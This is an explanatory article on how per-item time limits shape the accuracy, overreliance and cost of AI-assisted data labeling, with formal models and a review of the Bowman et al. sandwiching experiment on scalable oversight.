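# Time limits and speed–accuracy trade-offs in AI-assisted labeling

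## What a time limit does to a labeling task

Raters are people who label data or judge the outputs of AI models. Many have limited time for each item, and many get help from a model. Suppose a rater has five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a short story. The story is about 5,000 words long and would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so she cannot read it all. She can chat with a language model that has the full text and ask it for a summary, the relevant passage, or the best case for each of the four answers. The model sometimes gets the story wrong, but she can search the text to check whether a quotation is real. When the time runs out, the software submits whichever answer she has selected. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment built around this task.

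How much the model helps the rater depends on the time limit for each item. With half an hour, she could read the story herself and the model would matter much less, but with thirty seconds she could do little except ask it for the answer and accept what came back. A measurement of the model's help under one time limit may therefore not hold under another.

Developers use such labels to train and test models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for steering chat models, people judge outputs and the model is trained to produce more of what they prefer. If raters reward a confident mistake, the model learns to make it. In testing, a wrong label either makes a correct output look wrong or hides a real error. Bowman and colleagues are concerned with the longer-term problem of how people can supervise systems that may be better than they are at the task. They call this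 problem scalable oversight.

The main reason to limit time is money. Surge AI, the labeling company that recruited the raters for that experiment, pays at least $20 per hour of active work. At that rate, a five-minute label costs about $1.67 and a thirty-minute label costs $10, so 100,000 labels with one rater each would cost roughly $167,000 or $1 million. Researchers also use short limits to keep a competent reader from being able to do the task alone, which puts her in a position similar to that of a person judging a model that knows more than she does.

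### Forms of assistance

Assistance means anything a model gives the rater before she settles on a final label. The simplest form is a suggested answer. An explanation adds reasons for the suggestion. A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in the output, such as a wrong date in a summary, and need not propose a label. In a chat, the rater decides what to ask the model. In a debate, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and the rater judges between the arguments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where raters checked facts, the displays included search results, supporting evidence and the model's confidence.

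All kinds of AI assistance take time to use, and some take more than others. A rater can copy a suggestion in seconds, but she has to read a critique and compare it with the output. In a chat, she also has to think of a good question.

The effect of a time limit may also depend on when the rater sees the AI's suggestion. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI-before, where the rater sees the suggestion with the question, from AI-after, where she answers first, then sees the suggestion and can revise her answer. AI-after requires an unaided attempt on every item. AI-before lets her skip that attempt, which can save time but may also make her rely too much on the suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that people anchor on the suggestion, adjust away from it with effort, and may stop adjusting too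 early when time is short.

### The accuracy–time curve

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its study back to 1899 for bodily movements and to 1911 for choices, when the psychologist Henmon had people judge which of two lines was longer. On the dominant account, a person collects evidence bit by bit and answers once it passes some threshold. A lower threshold gives a quicker but less reliable answer, because the noise in the evidence has had less chance to average out.

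An accuracy–time curve plots the share of correct labels against the time spent per item. At the left end the rater is guessing, so with four options she is right 25% of the time. After a short delay, in which she has learned nothing useful yet, the curve climbs steeply, and then it flattens towards a ceiling. The ceiling is the accuracy she would reach with all the time she wanted, and for a hard question it may lie well below 100%. Heitz describes the usual mathematical fit as an exponential approach to a limit. Written for the share of correct answers, it is:

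A(t) = g + (c − g)(1 − e^(−r(t − d))), for t > d

Here g is the guessing level, c the ceiling, d the initial delay and r the rate at which accuracy climbs. Before time d, accuracy stays at g. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, reported a different shape, in which the log odds of a correct response rise linearly with time across many tasks. For comparing assisted and unassisted raters, the exact formula matters less than the fact that each curve applies to one kind of rater, item and assistance.

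Suppose, using invented numbers, that the story question has a guessing level of 25%, a ceiling of 90% and a delay of one minute, with or without the model. The model changes only the rate, from 0.1 to 0.3 per minute. At five minutes the unassisted rater is right 46% of the time and the assisted rater 70%, so assistance adds 24 percentage points of accuracy at equal time, which is the vertical distance between the curves. The unassisted rater needs 13 minutes to reach 70%, so assistance saves eight minutes at equal accuracy, which is the horizontal distance.

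The two readings are equally correct, and they can move in opposite directions. At thirty minutes the unassisted rater has reached 86% and the assisted rater is at her ceiling of 90%, so the vertical gain has shrunk to about four points. But the assisted rater reached 86% in under 11 minutes, so the horizontal saving is more than 19 minutes. From the same two curves, a researcher who fixed the time at thirty minutes would report that the model barely improves accuracy, while one who let people stop at 86% would report that it cuts labeling time by almost two thirds.

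Real assistance can change where the accuracy curve starts and its ceiling, as well as its slope. A rater who immediately copies the suggested answer is as accurate as the assistant, so if the assistant is right 60% of the time, her curve starts near 60% instead of 25%. Assistance can also lower the ceiling if a plausible wrong suggestion keeps influencing her even when she has plenty of time. The assisted and unassisted curves then cross, so help that raises accuracy at two minutes can reduce it at twenty. Above the assisted ceiling, the horizontal reading is undefined because assisted raters never reach that accuracy. A formal model can specify more precisely when extra time makes help more valuable and when it makes it less valuable.

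### Limits, timers, quotas and free pacing

"Working under time constraints" can mean several arrangements, and they put raters at different places on the curve.

When an enforced limit runs out, the rater can no longer work on the item. In the five-minute reading task, whatever answer she has selected by then is submitted, even if it is a guess. Researchers mostly measure accuracy in this setting because they have set the time, but they have set only a maximum. If assisted raters submit after three minutes while unassisted raters use all five, the accuracy gap leaves out the two minutes saved, so the results should also include the time raters used.

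A recommended time lets the rater decide when to stop, but influences her through a visible timer. Swaroop and colleagues gave participants a 60-second countdown for each logic puzzle. The digits turned orange at ten seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers, but nobody had to stop. In the AI-after condition, the timer was reset to 20 seconds for the second look. When raters can choose when to stop, both accuracy and time are outcomes, and the recommended time is a poor guide to how long people took.

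A quota sets a number of items for an hour or a shift. It constrains the average time per item, so a rater can spend ten minutes on one hard item and make up for it by rushing the next five. Swaroop's participants also worked in timed shifts, in which they had to answer as many puzzles as possible, which resembles a quota without a minimum. Output per hour is the natural measure, but it can reward guessing. A rater who guesses among four options every five seconds produces 180 correct labels an hour on average, while the unassisted reader in the example above, at five minutes per question, produces fewer than six. The guesser looks far more productive unless someone checks the labels and penalises the wrong ones.

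Self-paced raters have no time limit, so how long they take depends on how sure they want to be. Researchers usually measure this time from the log as the interval between opening an item and submitting it, which includes any breaks. *Human-AI Complementarity* dropped the few tasks that took longer than an hour. Swaroop and colleagues removed participants who spent far longer on one question than on the rest, along with those who repeatedly answered in under three seconds.

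Time pressure is the rater's need to work faster than she would choose to, which is different from the time limit itself. A one-hour limit on a five-minute task creates no time pressure, but a visible timer may create a lot of it even when the limit isn't enforced.

Self-paced times are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because raters can use the benefit of assistance in different ways. When assistance improves a rater's speed–accuracy curve, she can work as long as before and be more accurate, or reach her previous accuracy and stop sooner. She can also stop so early that she is less accurate than she was without help. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) defines time saved by comparing completion times with and without AI. This comparison is enough for one of the paper's aims, studying whether people correctly predict their own working time,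 but it does not hold accuracy equal.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a thought experiment in which two analysts use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second only reads the draft and finishes in six minutes, saving 28 more minutes but sending out the brief with both wrong figures. Lijo proposes reporting time saved alongside the change in errors that get through, based on an independent audit of finished work done with and without the tool. If the tool is faster but lets more errors through, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even time for dealing with each error later. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra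 errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. The comparison still requires an estimate of the time lost to an error in a training label, which is often the hard part.

### Tracing the whole curve

An experiment with one time limit gives one point on each curve. Sorting self-paced answers by time doesn't reliably give the rest, because people take longer on harder items. Suppose a rater spends two minutes on each easy question and gets 90% right, and spends twenty minutes on each hard one and gets 60% right. Sorted by time, her answers seem to get worse the longer she thinks, even if every extra minute helped. Self-paced data may also lack the quick part of the curve, because people with no limit tend to answer once they feel confident, as *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* points out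 for laboratory tasks.

The response-deadline method avoids this by making people answer at times the experimenter sets. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) used it with 148 people who sorted photographs into 16 categories, where a guess is right about 6% of the time. A beep sounded at a fixed interval after each photograph appeared, and an answer counted only if it came close to the beep. The interval was 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds, with one block of trials for each. Average accuracy in each block gives one point on the curve. Hard photographs cannot end up mostly among the slow answers, because the interval did not depend on the photograph.

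Heitz distinguishes deadlines from response signals, which are easy to confuse. With a deadline, people may answer at any moment before the limit, and they get a warning if they answer late. With a response signal, they may answer only when a cue comes, and the experimenter can vary the delay so that nobody can predict it. The difference matters for labeling because a rater who knows she has five minutes will skim and search from the start, while one who expects thirty minutes and is interrupted after five will know the opening pages well and the ending not at all. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* lists a simpler method, "a posteriori deadlines", in which people work freely but get credit only for correct answers given within some chosen time. This method raises a similar doubt, because the people had no reason to hurry.

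The method also requires much more data. Heitz estimates that most such experiments need several times the usual number of observations, even with choices that take a second or less. Testing the story task at limits of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 minutes would take up to 67 minutes of rater time per question, compared with five minutes for the five-minute limit alone. Each limit would also need new raters or new questions, because a rater who has already answered a question can't answer it again as if it were new.

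### The overreliance rate

Even a complete accuracy–time curve doesn't show how a rater reached her score. Suppose an assistant suggests answers to 100 items and gets 90 right. A rater who accepts every suggestion scores 90%. A second rater who checks the suggestions, correcting six of the ten wrong ones but overruling six of the right ones, also scores 90%.

The two raters differ in their overreliance rate, the share of the assistant's wrong suggestions that a rater accepts. It is 100% for the first rater and 40% for the second. If both would have scored 80% alone, a study of average accuracy would find the same ten-point gain for each. But the first rater's labels are copies of the model's answers. A developer who already had those answers learns nothing by paying for the labels, and training the model on them would also train it on its own errors. If a shorter time limit makes the second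 rater stop checking and accept everything, her accuracy stays at 90% while her overreliance rate rises from 40% to 100%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the shorter limit did no harm.

The rate is hard to estimate when the assistant is good, because few of its suggestions are wrong. With ten wrong suggestions, each one moves the rate by ten percentage points, so a steady estimate needs either many items or an assistant that errs more often. Definitions also vary a little. Swaroop and colleagues count suggestions that were acceptable but not the best available, along with those that were plainly wrong. Agreement with a wrong suggestion also does not prove that the suggestion caused it. A rater who ignored the assistant and guessed among four options would still pick its wrong answer a quarter of the time. AI-after helps because it records the rater's first answer, which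 distinguishes raters who were misled into dropping a right answer from those who had already picked the same wrong one.

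## A model of how time changes the value of assistance

In the worked example of the reading task, the AI's help only made the rater's accuracy rise faster. A suggested answer works differently, because the rater can submit it immediately or use any further time to check it. A simple model shows how the value of the suggestion depends on the time budget, which is the time a rater may spend on one item. The model's parameters are invented, so its results illustrate the reasoning and do not predict real raters' scores.

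### The two curves

For a rater working alone, the model uses the exponential curve from the previous section without the initial delay. Some letters have new meanings here:

Unassisted accuracy = A − (A − g)e^(−t/τ)

Time t is in minutes, g is the guessing level (0.25, as with four options) and A is the ceiling (0.93). The time scale τ is 8 minutes, so after 8 minutes the rater's accuracy has risen about 63% of the way from guessing to her ceiling. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fitted a curve of nearly this form to people's judgements about dots, made within 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. The model here assumes that the curve also applies to half an hour of reading.

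The assisted rater sees the suggestion with the question (the AI-before arrangement) and submits it unless she has checked it and changed her mind:

Assisted accuracy = m + v(t)[(1 − m)c − m·f]

Here m is the assistant's accuracy (0.60), and v(t) = 1 − e^(−t/s) is the chance that the labeler has checked the suggestion by time t, with s = 4 minutes. A check corrects a wrong suggestion with probability c (0.7) and overturns a right one with probability f (0.05). The bracket is the net gain from a check. Of every 100 suggestions, 40 are wrong, and checking them all corrects 28 of these but overturns 3 of the 60 right ones. Accuracy therefore rises by 25 percentage points.

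*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) splits assisted accuracy in the same way for questions with two answers. Accuracy is the chance that the person agrees with the AI when it is right, multiplied by how often it is right, plus the chance that she disagrees when it is wrong, multiplied by how often it is wrong. In the model, both of the person's chances depend on time.

| Time per item | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Wrong suggestions accepted |
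|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33% | 66% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 57% | 78% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 74% | 83% | 36% |
| 17 minutes | 85% | 85% | 31% |
| 30 minutes | 91% | 85% | 30% |

The last column is the overreliance rate, 1 − v(t)·c. This assumes that a rater who rejects a wrong suggestion always finds the right answer. With four options, she could instead choose another wrong answer, which would make the overreliance rate lower than the table shows.

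The accuracy gain is largest at the start, at 35 points, and shrinks from then on. The time saved grows from about 6 minutes to 7, then shrinks to zero near 17 minutes. An unassisted rater needs almost 6 minutes to match the accuracy of a suggestion that the assisted rater copies immediately, and 12 minutes to reach the 78% accuracy that the assisted rater reaches in 5.

Raters who choose their own pace can use assistance to gain some accuracy and save some time. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who had to pick out a hostile ship were more accurate with an automated aid than without it, and took about 16 steps per trial instead of 20.

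More time can also increase the accuracy gain if checking is quick enough. The gain grows at the start when [(1 − m)c − m·f]/s is greater than (A − g)/τ, that is, when checking adds accuracy faster than unaided work does. With the other numbers unchanged, this requires s to be below about 3 minutes. If each suggestion comes with the passage that supports it, so that s is 1 minute, the gain rises from 35 points to 43 after about a minute and a quarter, then declines. A very short limit would understate the value of such an assistant because it would stop raters before they could check its suggestions.

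### Why the curves cross

The curves cross because the assisted rater checks the suggestion instead of doing the task afresh. Given half an hour, the unassisted rater reads the whole story and reaches 93% accuracy. The assisted rater looks for evidence for or against the suggested answer and stops once she has decided, so her accuracy levels off at 85%. If she then read the whole story and answered the question herself, she could also reach 93%, and the curves would not have to cross.

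With these numbers, seeing the assistant's wrong answers makes the rater less accurate on those questions. To reach 93% overall, the unassisted rater must get at least 82.5% of them right, even if she gets every other question right. The assisted rater gets only 70% of them right (c = 0.7). The crossing therefore cannot be explained simply by the assistant's errors falling on the hardest questions, which any rater would get wrong. If c were 0.9, the two ceilings would be equal.

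A crossing in real data would therefore suggest that the suggestion had replaced work the rater would otherwise have done. With a five-minute limit, the crossing would not appear, because the assisted rater is still 21 points ahead at that point.

### When checking raises average accuracy

Checking raises average accuracy only if the bracket in the assisted formula is positive, so that corrections outnumber spoiled answers. Rearranging (1 − m)c > m·f gives the condition:

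m < c/(c + f)

With c = 0.7 and f = 0.05, the limit is 0.7/0.75, or about 93%. It matches the unassisted ceiling only by coincidence. The assistant's accuracy is below the limit exactly when more than half of the rater's overrulings are right. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, about 90% of the overrulings are right.

The limit is sensitive to f because most suggestions from a good assistant are right, and each right suggestion is a chance to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If f doubles to 0.10, the limit falls to 87.5%.

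Data from *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of realistic values for c and f. In the first of two online experiments, 46 people, who didn't need medical training to take part, looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice on whether a bone was broken. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to other people. Participants agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice, so f was 0.18 and c was 0.74, which puts the limit at about 80%. The advice was right on about 65% of trials, so by these figures looking at the X-ray raised accuracy to about 79%. If the advice had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have scored 81%, nine points less than by copying it. But they might well have agreed more often with better advice, so c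 and f have to be measured again for each assistant.

### When the purpose is to find the assistant's errors

Suppose the assistant improves to m = 0.95 while c and f stay at 0.7 and 0.05. Its accuracy is now above the limit, so extra time makes the average label worse. In a batch of 1,000 items, the assistant makes 50 errors. Raters who check everything correct 35 of them but change about 48 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to just under 94%.

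Raters still catch more errors with extra time, correcting about 8 of the 50 with one minute per item, 25 with five minutes, and 35 with thirty. A developer who wants the most accurate labels should have raters copy the assistant's suggestions, or use the suggestions without paying raters at all. But copying is useless for finding out where the assistant fails, and for that purpose the longer budget is better, even though its average accuracy is lower.

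Raters' overrulings help find the assistant's errors, even though most overrulings are wrong. Raters who check all 1,000 items overrule the assistant on about 83, and the assistant is wrong on 35 of those. An expert who reviews only the disputed items finds an error in 42% of them, while 83 items chosen at random would contain about four errors. A study of how well raters find errors should report how many of the assistant's errors they caught and how many false alarms they raised, because average accuracy combines the two and can fall even when raters catch many errors.

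The arithmetic holds c and f fixed, so time changes only the chance that a check has happened. In practice, a hurried check may miss more errors (lower c) or reject more good answers because of a misreading (higher f), and either change lowers the limit. A rater with plenty of time might lower f by looking again before overruling a suggestion, so average accuracy could rise with time even with an excellent assistant.

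### Why time pressure may increase reliance

In the model, reliance rises under a short limit simply because labelers do fewer checks. Psychologists have proposed more detailed mechanisms, which imply different amounts of damage from time pressure.

One is the anchoring that Swaroop and colleagues suspect, where a hurried person stops adjusting away from the suggestion too early. Rastogi and colleagues cite an argument by Lieder and colleagues that stopping early can itself be reasonable, since each further adjustment takes time and may add little accuracy. They describe the pull of the suggestion with an exponent in Bayes' rule:

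P(answer | evidence, advice) ∝ P(evidence | answer)^α × P(advice | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

A person who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents equal to 1. An anchored person has β above 1, so the advice counts for more than it should. Suppose a rater is predicting whether a student will pass a course, with both outcomes equally likely beforehand. Her reading of the student's record favours "fail" by 3 to 1. The assistant is right 70% of the time and suggests "pass", so its advice favours "pass" by 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. With β = 1, she answers "fail", since 3 is more than 2.3. With β = 2, the advice counts as 5.4 to 1 and she accepts "pass".

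The same formula shows that relying more on suggestions under time pressure need not be a bias. If she has time to read only half the record, her evidence may favour "fail" by just 2 to 1. She should then accept "pass" even with β = 1, because her evidence is weaker and the suggestion is as good as before. To show anchoring, an experimenter needs to know how well people would have judged alone in the same time. A rise in agreement with wrong suggestions is not enough, and neither is Rastogi and colleagues' finding that people rejected more of the planted wrong predictions when they had more time.

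The other mechanism comes from evidence accumulation, the usual explanation of the speed–accuracy trade-off. In its best-known version, the drift diffusion model, a running total of noisy evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each possible answer, and drifts on average towards the correct one. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary. Advice may move the starting point towards the suggested answer, so that they need less evidence to accept the suggestion than to reject it.

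Time pressure brings the boundaries closer together. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the fitted boundary was 1.63 when people were told to be accurate and 1.29 when they were told to be fast. The same shift in starting point then covers a larger share of the distance to the boundary, so the advice has more influence on the answer.

Advice may instead change the rate at which evidence accumulates. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes one such model. Strickland and colleagues developed it using a task in which people judged whether two aircraft were on conflicting paths. Automated advice slowed the accumulation of evidence against its recommendation. When the aid was more reliable than the person, the advice also sped up the accumulation of evidence for its recommendation.

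The difference matters for time limits. In the drift diffusion model, with noise set at 1, the chance of reaching the right answer is:

P(right) = (1 − e^(−2d(b + x)))/(1 − e^(−4db))

Here d is the drift towards the right answer, b is the distance from the midpoint to each boundary, and x is the starting point, which is negative when it is nearer the wrong answer. The table uses invented values, with d = 1 for everyone, b = 1 for an unhurried person and b = 0.5 for a hurried one. Wrong advice either moves the starting point 0.25 towards the wrong answer or reduces the drift to 0.6.

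| | Wrong answers, unhurried | Wrong answers, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12% | 27% |
| Wrong advice moves the starting point | 21% | 54% |
| Wrong advice reduces the drift | 23% | 35% |

Without time pressure, the two kinds of influence do similar harm. Time pressure roughly triples the harm from the moved starting point and slightly reduces the harm from the reduced drift. A longer time limit would therefore help a great deal if advice mainly moves the starting point. If advice mainly changes how people take in the evidence, a longer limit would still reduce errors, but the harm from wrong advice would persist.

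Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, found what a moved starting point predicts. Seven people judged which way a briefly flashed pattern was tilted. When one direction was more common, they favoured it in the faster half of their answers, but in the slower half the bias was indistinguishable from zero. An online replication with 50 people gave the same result. Every pattern was tilted by the same small amount, so the slow answers were not simply answers to harder items. But the participants had learned their expectation over many trials, and a model's written suggestion may work differently.

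Van Maanen and colleagues found that participants had a starting preference for agreeing with advice on X-rays, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from people. They told participants to hurry at unpredictable moments throughout the experiments, so there was no unhurried condition for comparison.

van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested the combination directly. Seventy-four participants judged images resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human adviser. Each participant worked with and without time pressure, and received advice that was right 60% of the time or 80% of the time. When van Rossum fitted a drift diffusion model, advice acted mainly through the starting point, and the lean towards agreeing was generally stronger under pressure and with the better advice.

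The results for AI advice were less simple. With enough time, participants were biased against the AI adviser that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this bias, but it did not make participants rely more on the AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, pressure increased agreement only with the better advice. If the judgement had two possible answers, as the fitted model implies, advice that is right 60% of the time still deserves a little weight, so the hurried participants may have treated the weaker AI more sensibly than the unhurried ones. The thesis supports the starting-point mechanism, but it is a small study of quick visual judgements, and each participant saw only one type of adviser. A rater who reads a story for five minutes makes many small decisions about where to look and what to believe, and a single running total of evidence describes them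 only roughly at best.

### Why time pressure may reduce reliance

Both mechanisms assume that the rater has taken in the advice, but reading it also takes time. *From Recommendations to Decisions*, another master's thesis, uses cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory, to predict that explanations may disrupt people's work under a time limit. A hurried rater may skip the advice and answer from her first impression.

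Reading time is easy to add to the model. Suppose the suggestion comes at the end of an argument that takes two minutes to read. With a one-minute limit, the rater cannot get to the suggestion, so she does better to ignore the argument and work alone, scoring 33%. With three minutes, she can read the argument and has one minute left for checking. She scores 66%, compared with 46% if she works alone, and accepts 85% of the wrong suggestions. With thirty minutes, she accepts 30% of them.

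Her reliance on wrong suggestions therefore jumps from zero to a high level once she has time to read them, then declines as she gets time to check them. A researcher who compared one minute with three would conclude that time pressure reduces reliance, and one who compared three minutes with thirty would conclude the opposite. The two accounts are compatible. Which one applies depends on how long the assistance takes to read relative to the limit. A one-word suggestion takes almost no time to read, so pressure is more likely to increase reliance on it. If the assistance is a long critique or a debate, a labeler under a tight limit may not read it.

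The extra time people take to respond to AI advice, compared with human advice, seems too small to matter. Van Maanen and colleagues found a difference of 90 milliseconds in one experiment and 47 in the other, which they attributed to greater caution. Such a delay could affect a decision that takes a second, but not one that takes five minutes.

The order of events also matters. In the AI-after arrangement, the rater's own first answer may serve as the anchor. Pressure during the second look could then make her keep that answer, so she would rely less on both right and wrong suggestions. Swaroop and colleagues cite an AI-after experiment by Cao and colleagues in which pressure increased or reduced reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure came. Other results are also mixed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found slightly greater reliance among hurried pathologists,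 while in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis, a time limit had no significant effect on how often people took advice.

### Dividing a fixed number of hours

A developer usually buys a fixed number of rater hours and has to decide how to spread them. The general rule is to equalise the marginal gain, the accuracy that one more minute would add, across items. As long as another minute would add more on one item than on another, moving time to the first improves the total. In the model, the marginal gain on an item after t minutes is:

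[(1 − m)c − m·f]/s × e^(−t/s)

Suppose the assistant is right on 60% of the items in one half of a batch and 90% in the other, and there are five minutes per item on average. At the start, a minute adds about 6 percentage points of accuracy on an item from the less reliable half and 0.6 points on one from the more reliable half. Average accuracy is highest when items in the less reliable half get about nine and a half minutes each and the others get less than thirty seconds. It is then 86.5%, compared with 84.8% if every item gets five minutes.

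The best division of time changes if the purpose is to find errors. Spoiled answers no longer count against checking, so the marginal gain becomes (1 − m)c/s × e^(−t/s). With the same total hours, the less reliable half should get just under eight minutes per item and the more reliable half a little over two. A developer who is looking for errors should spread the time more evenly than one who wants accurate labels.

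This requires predicting where the assistant is likely to be wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues use the AI's own confidence to do so. They assume that more time improves accuracy on low-confidence items and reduces it on high-confidence ones. In this model, that means the assistant's accuracy is below c/(c + f) on the low-confidence items and above it on the others. Under that assumption, the best policy is to give every high-confidence item the minimum time and divide the rest among the low-confidence items. They recommend keeping the minimum above zero in case the AI's confidence is unreliable. That precaution matters a great deal in error-finding, because labelers following this policy spend the least time on the AI's confident mistakes.

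A labeling team can also choose between having one rater spend a long time on an item and having several raters each look at it briefly, then taking a majority vote. Voting works well when raters make unrelated mistakes. Showing every rater the same AI suggestion undermines this, because a wrong suggestion pushes them all towards the same wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20% of yes/no items. Each rater is right on 50% of those items and on 95% of the rest, so she scores 86% overall. If three such raters made independent errors, their majority vote would score 95%. But on the items where the assistant is wrong, the majority is right only half the time, just like each rater. The majority improves only on the other items, from 95% to 99%, so its overall score is 89%, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 90%.

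If raters are right on fewer than half of the items where the assistant is wrong, majority voting lowers accuracy on those items. In the original model, one rater who spends ten minutes on an item catches 64% of wrong suggestions and scores 83%. If three raters spend three minutes and twenty seconds each, each catches 40% and their majority catches about 35%. The majority scores 74%, nine points less than the single rater at the same cost. A very large panel of such hurried raters would reproduce the assistant's answers almost exactly and score 60%. In this model, each rater needs just over five minutes per item before voting starts to help against the assistant's errors.

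Disagreement between raters can show which items are worth a longer look. In the yes/no example, two raters agree on 82% of items, and a third vote can't change the result on any of these. If the third rater looks only at the disputed 18%, she can spend almost six times as long on each. If she then gets 90% of them right, overall accuracy is 93%, compared with 89% when all three raters look briefly at every item. The first two raters both accept a quarter of the assistant's wrong suggestions, and these account for most of the remaining errors. Extra time on disputed items can't reveal them. To find them, a rater has to answer without seeing the suggestion or take a longer look at a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed.

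## Experiments with a fixed time limit per question

Researchers who want to test whether people can supervise a model that is better than they are at a task need a way to score the supervision. In sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose tasks on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get correct answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end.

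In the full version that Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, retraining it if they like, until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then judge whether the non-experts were right. In Bowman and colleagues' own experiment, participants could only chat with the model, and an existing answer key replaced the experts.

Suitable tasks are hard to find because the non-experts must lack something the model has. This can be knowledge, as when most people face an exam question on property law, or time, as in Bowman's five-minute reading task, where capable readers count as non-experts because of the time limit. The limit also makes the answer key easier to produce, since ordinary readers without a limit can serve as the experts.

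Lack of time limits a rater less than lack of knowledge. A hurried reader who gets a quotation from the model can search the story for it and understand it when she finds it. Someone with no legal training may be unable to judge an argument about property law, however long she has. Timed reading therefore tests supervision in a case where checking is quick once the rater knows where to look.

The questions in that task come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test based on long texts, many of them science fiction stories. When its makers gave people 45 seconds with the story and strong incentives to answer correctly, people could not do so reliably. Bowman and colleagues take this to mean that one or two keyword searches are not enough. The check doesn't show how well a good searcher can do in five minutes.

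### Five minutes with a chat model

Bowman and colleagues tested five participants on QuALITY and another five on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters and was trained to be a helpful chat assistant. Participants had to ask it the questions themselves. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that simply asking the model for the answers would get less than three quarters right, and set a target of 80% or 90%.

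The story questions had a five-minute limit and the exam questions had none. The results leave out one participant from each task.

| | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted rater | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Unassisted raters, weighted vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoning attempts | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Assisted rater | 76.8% | 75.4% |
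| Assisted raters, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Published figure for humans | 93.5% (untimed) | 90.0% (estimate for experts) |

Assistance raised the average rater's accuracy on the stories by 28 percentage points. Assisted raters also beat the model's best result by 10 points, so they did more than copy its answers.

The weighted vote combines the four raters' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. It raised accuracy by another nine points among assisted raters but only about one point among unassisted ones. If all four had copied the same suggestion, voting would have changed nothing. Each rater had a separate chat, and the raters' different questions may have drawn out different passages and mistakes. A chat may therefore avoid some of the shared errors that arise when every rater sees the same fixed suggestion.

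Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the model worked. Bowman and colleagues point out that participants answered the assisted questions first, so any learning would favour the unassisted condition and make the model look less useful. Boredom could have had the opposite effect, since the unassisted questions came second and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers.

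Assistance also made people more confident. On the stories, average confidence rose from 38% to 75%. Unassisted raters had been too cautious, since they were right 49% of the time, and with the model's help their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. On the exam questions, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, about five points above accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured at each confidence level, fell from 17 points to 7 on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exam questions.

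One possible reason is that the raters could check the model's output against the story, while on the exam questions they had only that output and their own knowledge. Even so, the raters' weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence on 89 of the 100 story questions, and it was wrong on about 11 of them.

The limit seems to have changed how people used the model. Chats averaged 6.3 turns on the stories and 10.9 on the exam questions, and participants restarted the conversation 0.1 times per story question and 2.0 times per exam question. Restarting mattered because the model tended not to contradict its earlier answers. On the exam questions, participants found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question and to restart after each one. They took inconsistent replies as a sign that the model was unsure.

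Participants rarely cross-checked answers in separate chats on the stories, perhaps because of the time limit, as Bowman and colleagues suggest. Four chats in five minutes would have left little time for anything else. Participants may also have had less need to cross-check, since looking up a quotation is a more direct test than asking the model again.

The participant excluded from the story results scored 89% without help, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but thought this person was unusually good at speed-reading. Including this score would raise the unassisted average to about 57%, still slightly below the model's 59%. Excluding it fits sandwiching, which requires people who do worse than the model. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it also removes the kind of person the model is least likely to help. Five minutes was apparently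 enough for this participant to get close to their maximum accuracy, while the other four ran out of time when their accuracy could still have improved.

### What a single limit leaves open

The experiment had no group with a different time limit, so it measures the gain from assistance only at five minutes. The gain must be much smaller for readers with plenty of time, because untimed readers working as a group reached 93.5%, which leaves at most 6.5 points for assistance to add. The experiment can't show whether unassisted readers would overtake assisted readers in accuracy if both had more time.

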